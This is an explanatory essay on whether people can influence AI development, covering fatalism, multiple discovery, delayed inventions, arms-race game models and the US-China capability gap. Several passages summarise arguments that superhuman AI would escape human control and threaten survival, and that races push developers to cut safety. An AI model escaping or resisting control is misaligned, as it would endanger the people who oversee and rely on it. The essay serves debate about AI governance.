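# Whether people can influence the course of AI development: the case for and against fatalism

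## What it means to say that AI cannot be controlled

Fatalism about the control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the view that AI development will take the same course whatever anyone does. Fatalists usually have in mind the most capable systems: the large models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies train to write, program, reason and carry out tasks, and the stronger systems these companies hope to build next. Those future systems are often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine about as capable as a person in almost every way, or superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than any person.

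The view that AI cannot be controlled is common among people who build it. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who argues against this view in his newsletter Obsolete, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the *New York Times* in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Lovely also quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley ideology whose followers compare the combined force of technology and capital to an engine that "cannot be stopped".

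Critics of the industry can sound much the same. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) examines an October 2025 lecture in which US senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI might destroy 100 million jobs within ten years. The essay argues that Sanders treats AI as a force acting on society from outside, as does nearly every influential American who speaks about it. A few speeches are weak evidence for such a broad claim, but this view does contrast with that of academic specialists, who mostly describe technologies as things that societies shape.

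### Fatalism, determinism and pessimism

In everyday speech, fatalism is resignation to something that seems inevitable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism*, philosophers usually use the word for the view that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, records the sense that matters for AI, which is that nothing people choose or do affects what happens later.

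Determinism differs from fatalism in holding that every event follows from earlier causes, including human choices. Open Education Alberta's *Determinism*, a textbook chapter, illustrates the difference with a pot of water that will be boiling at 11:22. If this is fated, the water will be boiling at 11:22 even if the cook tries to empty the pot at 11:21. If determinism is true, the water boils because it sat on a heat source for long enough, and the cook's decision to put it there may well be part of the explanation.

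Even if the state of the world today already settles which AI models will exist in 2030, as a determinist may think, it does so partly through the decisions of executives, engineers and legislators. Different decisions would lead to different models. People often mistakenly conclude that because everything has a cause, nothing they do matters.

Taken literally, fatalism is hard to believe about anything that people make. Craig remarks that it looks "barely coherent", and every AI model so far has needed someone to pay for the electricity used to train it. A fatalist about AI therefore needs a more careful claim, usually that the outcome does depend on people's choices, but that if one person refuses to make a choice, someone else will make it. Lovely reports that people inside AI companies reason this way about their own work, believing that if they don't build it, someone else will.

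The claim that AI cannot be controlled depends on who is supposed to be unable to control it. A chief executive who thinks that her own resignation would change nothing may well be right, but she would need a further argument to conclude that an agreement among the leading governments would change nothing either. Fatalism about control is the view that no person, company or country can alter the course of AI, whether alone or together.

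In the study of technology, technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. The name is slightly misleading because, on this view, human choices are mainly responses to technology, which is closer to fatalism than to what philosophers call determinism.

Pessimists think the outcome will probably be bad, but unlike fatalists, they may also think people can change it. For example, a doctor who expects a patient to die without surgery is pessimistic about the illness, but she schedules the operation because she thinks it could help.

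### How companies make a frontier model

What people could influence depends on how AI is made. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. At first these numbers are useless. During a training run, the developer's computers feed the model huge quantities of text and other data, compare its predictions with that data, and adjust the numbers to make the next prediction slightly better. Later rounds of training reward the model for solving problems and for declining requests that the developer considers dangerous. All of this takes compute, the processing power used to train and run models. Specialists often count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic.

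Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, describe the hardware and electricity it requires in *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By their account, the largest data centres of 2025 housed hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and training a leading model used more than 100,000 chips for months. One common chip, Nvidia's H100, cost around $30,000. Each chip drew about as much power as an average American home, so a large site could use as much electricity as a small city.

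Few firms can make such chips, and the main one is TSMC in Taiwan. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes a key machine in the process, which prints circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. It weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain. They wrote the page to show that governments could enforce a ban, and they call their proposals first drafts, so their guesses about how hard a ban would be to evade deserve more caution than their description of the hardware.

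Few companies can afford to compete at this level. The Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, in *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), counted 44 models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had launched in 2026 by 18 November, 12 of them in the previous six weeks. The count includes small, cheap models as well as flagships, so it is a better measure of commercial activity than of technical progress. The leading company also changes. Late in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on an independent index of model capability, according to PYMNTS in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

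Once a model exists, its developer decides whether and how to release it. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which allows it to monitor how people use the model and withdraw it later. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, all released this way. The developer can instead publish the weights, as Baidu did with one model, according to PYMNTS. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall it.

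Followers catch up by reading published research, hiring people who worked on earlier models, and building on open weights. They also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy some of its ability cheaply. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given level of ability requires, and running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it did. Decisions about the first system of its kind therefore involve only a handful of companies and their easily spotted data centers, but decisions about the copies may involve anyone with a rack of chips. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concludes that halting development "gets harder every month".

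### Five things that people might influence

"Controlling AI" can refer to any of these stages, and a person may think one of them hopeless and another easy. Five objects of influence need separating:

- Whether anyone builds a given kind of system at all.
- When they build it.
- Who builds it: which companies, in which countries.
- What safeguards come with it, such as tests before release, protection against theft, and training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests.
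- How people use it once it exists.

The clearest current examples concern safeguards. According to TecAdmin, Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on 9 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 went to the general public, while Claude Mythos 5.2, which has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, went only to organisations that Anthropic had vetted. OpenAI likewise gave only approved security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model that found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. These cases don't establish whether anyone could have stopped the models from being developed, but they do show that developers can choose who gets access to a technology and with what safeguards.

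Deciding whether to build AI involves several choices, because people can develop it in different ways. Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025) distinguishes four: whether to pursue AGI or tools that serve human users, whether to automate existing tasks or create new ones for workers, whether to build all-purpose models or specialised ones, and whether countries develop AI as rivals or with some cooperation. The essay argues that the industry is currently choosing badly on all four and could choose otherwise. It points out that the computer mouse, hypertext and the internet came from people who wanted machines to complement human thought.

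Mechanize is a company that works towards automating whole jobs. In *The future of AI is already written*, its founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order regardless of what anyone chooses now. They call the choice between tools and full automation a false one. Yet they also write that bans can delay a technology, that regulating its use may be possible, and that people can choose between hastening full automation themselves and waiting for others to bring it about. The essay closes with a job advertisement for engineers who would like to "help accelerate the inevitable", which implies that the date is not fixed. Barnett and colleagues are fatalists about whether full automation will happen, but they think people can influence when it happens and who brings it about.

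The British philosopher John Gray is a fatalist about whether and when AI will be developed, and probably about safeguards, but he thinks people may have some control over how they use it. In *The human era is ending* (2023), he saw no chance of any pause in AI development and denied that anyone could direct AI only towards goals that people prescribe for it. But he allowed that some societies might opt out of the technology, and that others might manage to use it mainly for purposes they judge good. Sanders describes AI as an outside force, but he is not a fatalist about its effects. He proposes to cushion them with a 32-hour working week without loss of pay and higher taxes on the wealthy.

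### Views on danger and views on control

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the people most frightened of AI, but they are not fatalistic about it. Their book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), is that losing control of superhuman AI is the "default outcome" of building it, with consequences that threaten human survival. But they write in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the book's website, that humanity "absolutely has the ability to impede technological progress". They complain that governments use this ability far too much on medicines, housing and hairdressers. The book's *Resources for Chapter 13* sets out their remedy, a long global ban on advanced AI development.

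The argument makes little sense unless two meanings of "control" are kept separate. AI researchers often use the word to mean that operators can keep a running system within bounds. Fatalism concerns control over development, meaning people's influence on what gets built and how. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody could control a superintelligence made with anything like present methods, but that people can still control whether one is made.

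Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, are optimistic about control in both senses. They think keeping AI systems in check does not look especially hard, and they say that rejecting technological determinism is a core premise of their work. Although they call AI "normal", they compare it to electricity and expect its effects to be profound. They argue that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, well after a company has developed it, and that individuals, institutions and governments have many opportunities to intervene in between. They therefore worry less about how fast capabilities advance. Yudkowsky and Soares also think people can shape the outcome, but they would intervene during development, while Narayanan and Kapoor would focus on deployment.

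| Authors | Outcome they expect | Can people change the course? |
|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues, founders of Mechanize | Good: abundance, medical cures, longer lives | No; full automation will come, though people may delay it or regulate its use |
| Gray (2026), in *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it* | Bad: mass poverty, AI-enabled war, loss of human autonomy | No; there is no "we" that could halt the process |
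| Yudkowsky and Soares, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Human extinction, if anyone builds superintelligence by present methods | Yes, through a global ban, if it comes soon enough |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, AI as Normal Technology | Profound but gradual change, with benefits and harms | Yes, mainly where people deploy AI |

Gray is pessimistic, but he does not predict human extinction. He thinks that a nuclear war between AI-enabled powers would kill billions of people but would be more likely to destroy the machines, which need electricity and fresh water, than the human species. Because the four positions in the table were hand-picked, they can't show how the two kinds of belief are related among people at large. They show only that serious people hold each pairing, so an argument that AI is dangerous is not also an argument that nobody can stop it.

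### The fatalist case as a set of premises

Fatalists rarely set out their reasoning in full. Put together from what they write, it runs like this:

1. Invention follows a fixed path. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist somebody will soon find the next, so people discover the sequence and do not choose it. Barnett and colleagues rely on this premise most heavily.
2. Competition compels everyone. A company or country that holds back loses ground to its rivals, so each goes on, including those who would prefer to stop. The mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 had called an ultra-intelligent machine necessary for human survival, came to suspect by 1998 that it would mean extinction and that international competition would prevent people from averting it, as Gray recounts.
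3. Humanity lacks the wisdom to stop. People have conflicting values and no common will, and a shared danger does not supply one. Gray held a version of this long before chatbots: Farnam Street's *John Gray* quotes his book *Straw Dogs*, in which he wrote that technology "is not something that humankind can control".
4. So effort is wasted. Whatever campaigners, researchers or governments do about the course of AI, the result will be the same, a conclusion with an ancient relative in what philosophers call the Idle Argument.

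The first three premises are about how knowledge grows, what rivals have reason to do, and what people are like. Each could be true even if the other two were false. People without rivals might still discover AGI by chance once the hardware existed, and wise people might still end up in a race that none of them wanted. A fatalist who gives up one premise can therefore fall back on another, which makes the case harder to answer than a single argument would be. The conclusion is also broader than any of the premises, because it covers all five objects of influence, including safeguards and use, while the premises are mostly about whether someone will build the technology.

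## The argument that inventions arrive whatever anyone chooses

Barnett and colleagues devote much of their October 2025 essay to the first premise, that invention follows a fixed path. Their company, Mechanize, works on the automation they call inevitable, so they gain if engineers and investors believe them. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't make it wrong.

Barnett and colleagues start with simple examples of one invention depending on another. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses, or light a house with electricity before learning to generate it. Strategy games display such dependencies as a "tech tree", a term Barnett and colleagues apply to technology as a whole.

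As evidence that the next step in a technology follows quickly once it is possible, proponents cite cases in which several people took it at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium, by passing a current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain a month later. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray each filed papers for almost the same telephone. Barnett and colleagues add an example from AI, estimating from Nvidia's revenue that enough compute to train a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship of 2023, first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 about two years later, in 2022.

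Their other evidence is that isolated societies end up with similar technologies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation and his had developed separately for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigated farms, street grids, the number zero, currency, tax officials and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

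Human cloning looks like an exception, because it has been feasible for about a generation but nobody has developed it. Barnett and colleagues reply that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that a proper test of the argument needs a technology with no close substitute.

### Older versions of the argument

Long before anyone applied the argument to AI, social scientists cited cases of people independently making the same invention as evidence that inventions are inevitable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which listed about 150 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that people had been compiling such lists for at least a century and a half, and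 that Macaulay, Engels and Einstein had all drawn similar conclusions.

Merton (1961) had already made the strongest form of this argument in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, claiming that all discoveries are in principle multiples. One of his examples, which *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts, was the chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's findings remained unknown after his death, and other scientists rediscovered them. Merton also pointed to scientists' anxiety about being first, as the historian John Hedley Brooke explains. Researchers hurry because they expect a rival to make the discovery before them, so a discovery with one discoverer may be one that others would soon have made.

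It is plausible that when only one person makes a discovery, others were close behind. But assuming so makes the thesis hard to refute, because discoveries made by one person then count as confirmation, just as those made by two people do.

Merton stated the conditions more carefully than fatalists usually do. He wrote that discoveries seem to become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated *and* a good number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton, but they say only that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. They rely on economic incentives, which they call unavoidable, to attract the investigators. Yet funding, law and professional reputation also affect what researchers work on. If these can draw enough people away from a problem, then its solution is no longer inevitable on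 Merton's account.

The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in *Do Machines Make History?* (1967) that technology advances in a fixed sequence, and he too cited simultaneous inventions as evidence. But he thought technology shaped society most strongly in a particular period, when capitalism had released technical change but the institutions for guiding it were still weak.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed a technological completion conjecture, under which people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases. This is a strong claim, because a permanent ban on one such capability while the rest of science continued would be a counterexample. But the conjecture doesn't specify when any capability will arrive. It is equally consistent with AGI in 2030 and AGI in 2300, and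 somebody deciding what to do about AI this decade needs to know which to expect.

### How often inventors coincide

A list of inventions that several people made independently can't show how common such cases are, because it leaves out the inventions that only one person made and those that nobody made. In the early 1960s, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of the problem, in which 1,000 blindfolded people each grasp an apple at random from a tree with 1,000 apples. The apples are the discoveries that are feasible at the time, and the people are researchers. There is an average of one hand per apple, but some apples end up with several hands on them and others with none.

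The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of independent chance events, gives the proportions. If people make each discovery *m* times on average, the share that they make exactly *k* times is *m*ᵏe⁻ᵐ/*k*!. Setting *m* to 1 gives:

| Times people make the discovery | Discoveries out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Never | 368 |
| Once | 368 |
| Twice | 184 |
| Three times | 61 |
| Four times or more | 19 |

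So people make about 26% of the possible discoveries more than once. These are 42% of all the discoveries anyone makes, enough to fill a long list of coincidences. But another 37% of the possible discoveries never happen. Ogburn and Thomas could have found 150 coincidences, or 1,500, in a world that never invented a large part of what it could have.

Real researchers crowd around the problems that look most valuable, which makes it more common for several of them to invent the same thing independently. They also move on when they hear that someone else has succeeded, which makes such coincidences rarer. Because these effects work in opposite directions, finding out how common coincidences are requires counting them.

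New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several estimates. In 1966, Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the natural sciences. Rivals had beaten 63% of them to a result at some point in their careers, but only 1.2% on their current project. If the respondents were on average halfway through their current projects, the risk was about 2.5% per project. Hill and Stein studied structural biology, where researchers deposit almost every protein structure in a shared databank before publication, so even teams that lose a race leave a record. More than one team had independently determined the structure of 2.9% of proteins. The rate for patents was much lower. From 1998 to 2014, the US patent office decided 1,329 disputes about who had invented something first, equal to roughly 0.02% of successful applications over a comparable period.

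These rates imply that an abandoned idea may go unpublished for a long time. If somebody else has a 2–3% chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 54–67%. This is a rough extrapolation, since the annual chance could rise as related knowledge accumulates or fall as researchers lose interest in the area.

The argument also treats all ideas alike, though some are much more likely to be rediscovered than others. Researchers submitted almost 50 times as many structures for the most popular group of proteins as for the median group. If, for illustration, an important idea had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, there would be only a 12% chance that nobody had rediscovered it after 20 years. New Things Under the Sun concludes that the main body of knowledge would have developed anyway, but that smaller lines of work could easily have gone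 differently. The discoveries most likely to be missed are those whose importance nobody can see in advance.

This is better evidence for the Mechanize view than the aluminium and telephone stories. Few inventions have looked as important in advance as AGI, and several rich companies are trying to build it. If one of them gave up, another would probably get there. But the chance of rediscovery depends on how many people are looking, and past decisions affected that number. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, notes that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and most of its staff did not expect ChatGPT to succeed. Drago thinks such decisions brought general AI decades closer. That figure is a guess, but it seems very unlikely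 that the investment boom would have started when it did without ChatGPT.

Rival AI companies build on one another's work, so their similar models are not independent discoveries like those of Hall and Héroult, who knew nothing of each other's work. Because followers learn so much from leaders, a pause by the leaders might slow the followers down too.

### Inventions that waited

Barnett and colleagues claim that inventions come *soon* after they become possible, but the historical evidence is against them. They include the wheel among the technologies that separate civilisations developed. Drago replies that the peoples of Mexico and Central America knew about wheels and put them on toys, but never used them for transport. The Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, but had no carts. Some historians blame a lack of suitable draught animals. Drago answers that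 people could have pushed handcarts, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods on the animals' backs. Whatever the cause, these peoples did not develop carts even though they had both prerequisites that matter to the Mechanize argument, a known principle and an obvious need.

Modern scientific communities also come to study different topics when they lose contact. During the First World War, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, whose work New Things Under the Sun describes, compared the titles of papers from the two camps and found that their topics grew less alike each year until the war ended. In the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that Americans had barely explored. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, had been stuck on one problem for 20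 years when he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on that kind of problem. Still, it is far from clear that Soviet ideas transformed American mathematics when they arrived after the Cold War. Perhaps the most important results had already spread between the two countries, or both sides had found them independently.

Penicillin is harder to reconcile with the view that a large enough reward guarantees a quick invention. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, recounts that Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but that nobody seriously tried to develop it as a drug until 1939. About 300,000 Americans died of bacterial illnesses in 1930 alone. People had noticed over thousands of years that moulds and plants could hold back bacterial growth, but had made so little use of this that Fleming's observation still counted as new.

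Penicillin shows that a very valuable idea can go undeveloped for eleven years even after its discoverer has published it. The case does not refute the completion conjecture, because nobody chose the delay and somebody did eventually develop the drug. Eleven years would be a long delay in AI, where only five years separated Google's 2017 transformer paper from the training of GPT-4. But penicillin went undeveloped because few people were paying attention to it. AGI gets plenty of attention, so a delay that long would have to be deliberate.

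### What convergence leaves open

Even if somebody will eventually build machines that can do every job, that would settle only the first of the five things people might influence, which is whether anyone builds them.

Barnett and colleagues concede that people can affect when an invention arrives. Drago objects that their position is unfalsifiable, because they can dismiss any technology that people steered as not decisive and any that people neglected as unimportant. This objection is fair against the claim that inventions arrive eventually, since no amount of waiting could disprove it, but less fair against the claim that they arrive soon, because the missing carts and the eleven idle years are evidence against that claim. Grace suspects that people who worry about AI make a related mistake by treating a temporary delay as worthless. A few more years would still be useful if they let researchers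 solve a safety problem.

People also have some influence over the order of inventions. Drago accepts that nobody could have built the internet before the industrial revolution. But at a given level of technology, people can choose what to work on first. They don't have to invent better ways of attacking computers before better ways of defending them, for example. Choosing the order so that protective technologies come early is called differential technological development. Drago's best example is renewable energy. Governments and investors supported it before it could compete with fossil fuels, and it is now competitive on cost.

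Drago wants assistive AI to get a similar head start over AI that replaces workers. He admits this would take money, foresight and concentrated effort, and that he can't guarantee it would work. He also co-founded Workshop Labs, which is building the kind of AI he recommends, so he, like Mechanize, has a commercial interest in the dispute. The renewable energy case shows that people can change the order in which inventions arrive, but not that assistive AI would stay competitive once full automation was available.

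The Mechanize essay's own examples show that it can also be uncertain who makes an invention. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and Bell got the patent. Von Ohain's jet was the first to fly, in 1939, the year Britain and Germany went to war. Someone who thought jet engines were inevitable would still have had good reason to care which air force got them first.

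The evidence of convergence has little bearing on safeguards and use. We can't infer how safe smelters were or who owned them from the fact that two chemists found the same smelting process. Similarly, someone who believes full automation will happen can consistently think that societies will decide who owns the machines and how to share what they produce.

Keller, in *Water Above the Ocean*, defends a determinism that allows for all this. Keller thinks that the way a society produces things largely shapes its politics, and therefore worries about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. But Keller points out that some water sits in mountain lakes rather than the ocean, and some ice has stayed frozen for more than a million years. Similarly, Keller thinks Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia left it slowly and peacefully, while India's independence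 displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. Keller does not conclude that AI should stop, and expects many people to die because of delays to life-saving technologies such as self-driving cars. Keller objects that Mechanize is leaving society less time to prepare by speeding up AI, and thinks its founders should argue that the benefits justify this instead of presenting themselves as powerless to change what happens.

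Multiple discovery most strongly supports the claim that individual inventors are replaceable. If Whittle had given up in 1936, von Ohain would still have built a jet engine. The claim is less certain in AI. Drago reports that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and, after a refusal, reportedly half a billion more. Companies may pay such sums to gain a few months on a rival, so the offer doesn't prove that the technology depends on its star researchers. But even if individual inventors are replaceable, the coincidence of 1937 doesn't show what would have happened if Whittle and von Ohain had both stopped, or if their governments had agreed not to build jets.

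## The argument that competition forces everyone to continue

Britain and Germany were never likely to agree in 1937 not to develop the jet engine, because each thought it might soon be at war with the other. Fatalists generalise from cases like this to their second premise, that rivalry compels countries and companies to keep developing a technology even if they would prefer to stop.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe gave a careful version of the argument in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). Historians who study a machine closely usually find that people argued over it and could have designed it differently, and many reject determinism for that reason. Dafoe replied that such choices can be real and still make little difference in the long run, because military and economic competition acts on societies somewhat as natural selection acts on organisms. Societies whose technologies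 bring them wealth and power tend to conquer the others, outgrow them or frighten them into imitation, whether or not anyone wants that result.

Japan's rulers, for example, faced no serious foreign threat for more than two centuries and did little to improve their guns. American steam warships arrived in 1853, and within twenty years Japan had a conscript army and its first railway.

This mechanism needs strong competition and plenty of time, and it selects only for what helps a society compete. It gives us a reason to expect that powerful states will eventually have powerful AI, but not that they will have it in 2030 rather than 2060, or that they will skip safeguards that would barely weaken their competitive position. It also doesn't favour a technology that ruins whoever adopts it. But if one society's AI killed everyone, selection could not favour more cautious societies, because none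 would survive.

A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers to its domestic rivals first. A law covering every American company would remove that pressure, so people who use the argument against regulation usually talk about China. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

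### When racing pays

People who call AI an arms race usually have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. Grace starts from such a game, in which two players decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit, and a player who builds alone also takes 10 units from the other.

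She then adds a chance, *p*, that any building at all destroys everything, which costs each player 10. A lone builder gains 9 if the world survives and loses 11 if it doesn't, an average of 9 − 20*p*. A lone abstainer loses 10 either way. The average payoffs to one player are:

| | Rival builds | Rival abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Player builds | −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p* |
| Player abstains | −10 | 0 |

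If the rival abstains, building pays only when 9 − 20*p* is above zero, so when *p* is below 0.45. If the rival builds, joining in pays when −1 − 10*p* is better than −10, so when *p* is below 0.9. Grace works through only the case of *p* = 0.5, but her payoffs imply three zones:

- Below 0.45, each player should build whatever the other does. This is the familiar arms race.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each player should copy the other. Two builders have no reason to stop and two abstainers have no reason to start, but the abstainers are much better off.
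- Above 0.9, nobody should build, even if the rival is building.

The players' choices depend on their beliefs about *p*, which may differ. Suppose one thinks the chance of catastrophe is 20% and the other thinks it is 70%. The optimist builds. The pessimist expects this, and by her own estimate she loses 8 units if she builds too and 10 if she doesn't, so she builds. She would have abstained if her rival had shared her fears. A single optimistic competitor can therefore be enough to give a company a reason to build AI, even if the company sincerely believes that AI is very dangerous.

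Grace invented the stakes, as she says, and the answer depends on them. In her game, defeat by a rival is exactly as bad as the destruction of everything. If each player would lose 100 units from destruction instead of 10, building alone would be worthwhile only when *p* was below about 8%.

The threshold of 0.9 would stay the same, because the game assumes that a player whose rival is already building adds no danger by joining in. This seems wrong for AI, since a close race leaves everyone less time to make systems safe. Suppose destruction counts as a loss of 100 and a second builder raises the chance of it by five percentage points. Joining in is then worthwhile only if the chance of destruction from the rival alone is below 40%. These numbers are invented, as Grace's are, but they show how much the excuse that "they will build it anyway" depends on adding almost no danger oneself.

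Grace also describes a model in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed, and half of a player's safety work carries over to its rival. In her example, which seems to favor racing, an unsafe AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and would be somewhat more likely than the player to misuse a safe AGI. Racing would give the player an even chance of winning with an unsafe AGI. The player still does best to put all its effort into safety and give up any chance of finishing first, because that brings the rival halfway to full safety. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which it might not do. Grace doesn't think much of the models, but she trusts them more than the intuition that a player in a race must go faster.

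### How many teams, and what they know

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models a race to build AI among any number of teams. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI is safe, and an unsafe AI is a disaster for everyone. All teams have the same level of enmity, also from 0 to 1, which measures how much they mind a rival winning safely.

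When every team knows every other team's skill, the leader can maintain a level of safety up to its lead divided by the enmity between the teams. If it aims higher, the runner-up will find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and the greatest possible enmity, the leader's AI is safe 30% of the time. Halving the enmity raises this to 60%, as would doubling the lead.

Extra teams tend to make disaster more likely because they shrink the gap between the best team and the next. More surprisingly, information about teams' skill also tends to make disaster more likely. If enmity is at its maximum and each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, face a 50% chance of disaster. If they know everyone's skill, the chance averages 67%, because teams that discover they are nearly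 equal drop nearly all their precautions. With five teams, the chance is 80% without this information and averages 83% with it.

Nobody in this model can make an agreement or decline to build. In practice, knowledge of a rival might make an agreement possible, so the model is a poor reason to conclude that governments should know less about one another's AI programmes. It does explain why the size of the American lead matters so much to the argument about China, since a leader with a long lead can be cautious but may not be able to if the lead shrinks.

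### How far ahead the United States is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a single index of capability. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have reached the same scores an average of seven months later, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The newest models in that comparison date from December 2025.

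Estimates for 2026 vary more. In July, NDTV reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the best Chinese open-weight models to be four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In September, the Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026) quoted a specialist who called the American lead "narrow and fragile". It also reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model ranked third in the world in July, had dropped to ninth. By November the gap seemed to be growing again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put it at up to nine months, after the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms and American companies made their models harder to copy.

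All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long Chinese models will take to reach the current American level. The second figure is harder to estimate, and it is the one that matters if American companies pause. Chinese companies have so far had more advanced American models to learn from, so a seven-month gap does not mean that they would catch up seven months into a pause.

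### What a slowdown would cost

In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to estimate how much difference that help makes. It relied mainly on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese firms rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, that advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. Since 16 is four doublings, each doubling adds a little over three months. The institute estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months for China. That equals two doublings, so 80,000 Hours likens it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

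ChinaTalk suspects that the full benefit of following American labs is larger. Chinese labs can also buy training data more cheaply months after American labs paid full price, and can learn which research ideas worked. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, likewise thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

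One weakness of the estimate is that the 16-fold figure compares leading labs, and comparing whole countries gives a smaller one. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis in which the United States has 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China has 14%, a ratio of about five. If each doubling is worth about three months, a five-fold advantage is worth about eight months. That is close to the gap Epoch AI observed, so distillation would explain very little of it.

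It is also uncertain how much of a lead in time a compute advantage gives. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a ten-fold advantage with one to two years, while the Institute for Progress's rate would make it about 11 months. American companies also often hold back their best models for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds two months to the gap to account for this, which makes the total nine months rather than seven.

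Direct evidence about distillation is patchy. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own R1. One with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. The essay concludes that distillation probably lets a company match broad capabilities with several times less compute, though not ten times less. It also argues that companies short of chips probably don't make up the difference with more efficient methods. They do invent such methods, but richer labs can run more experiments, hire the best researchers and copy whatever their rivals publish.

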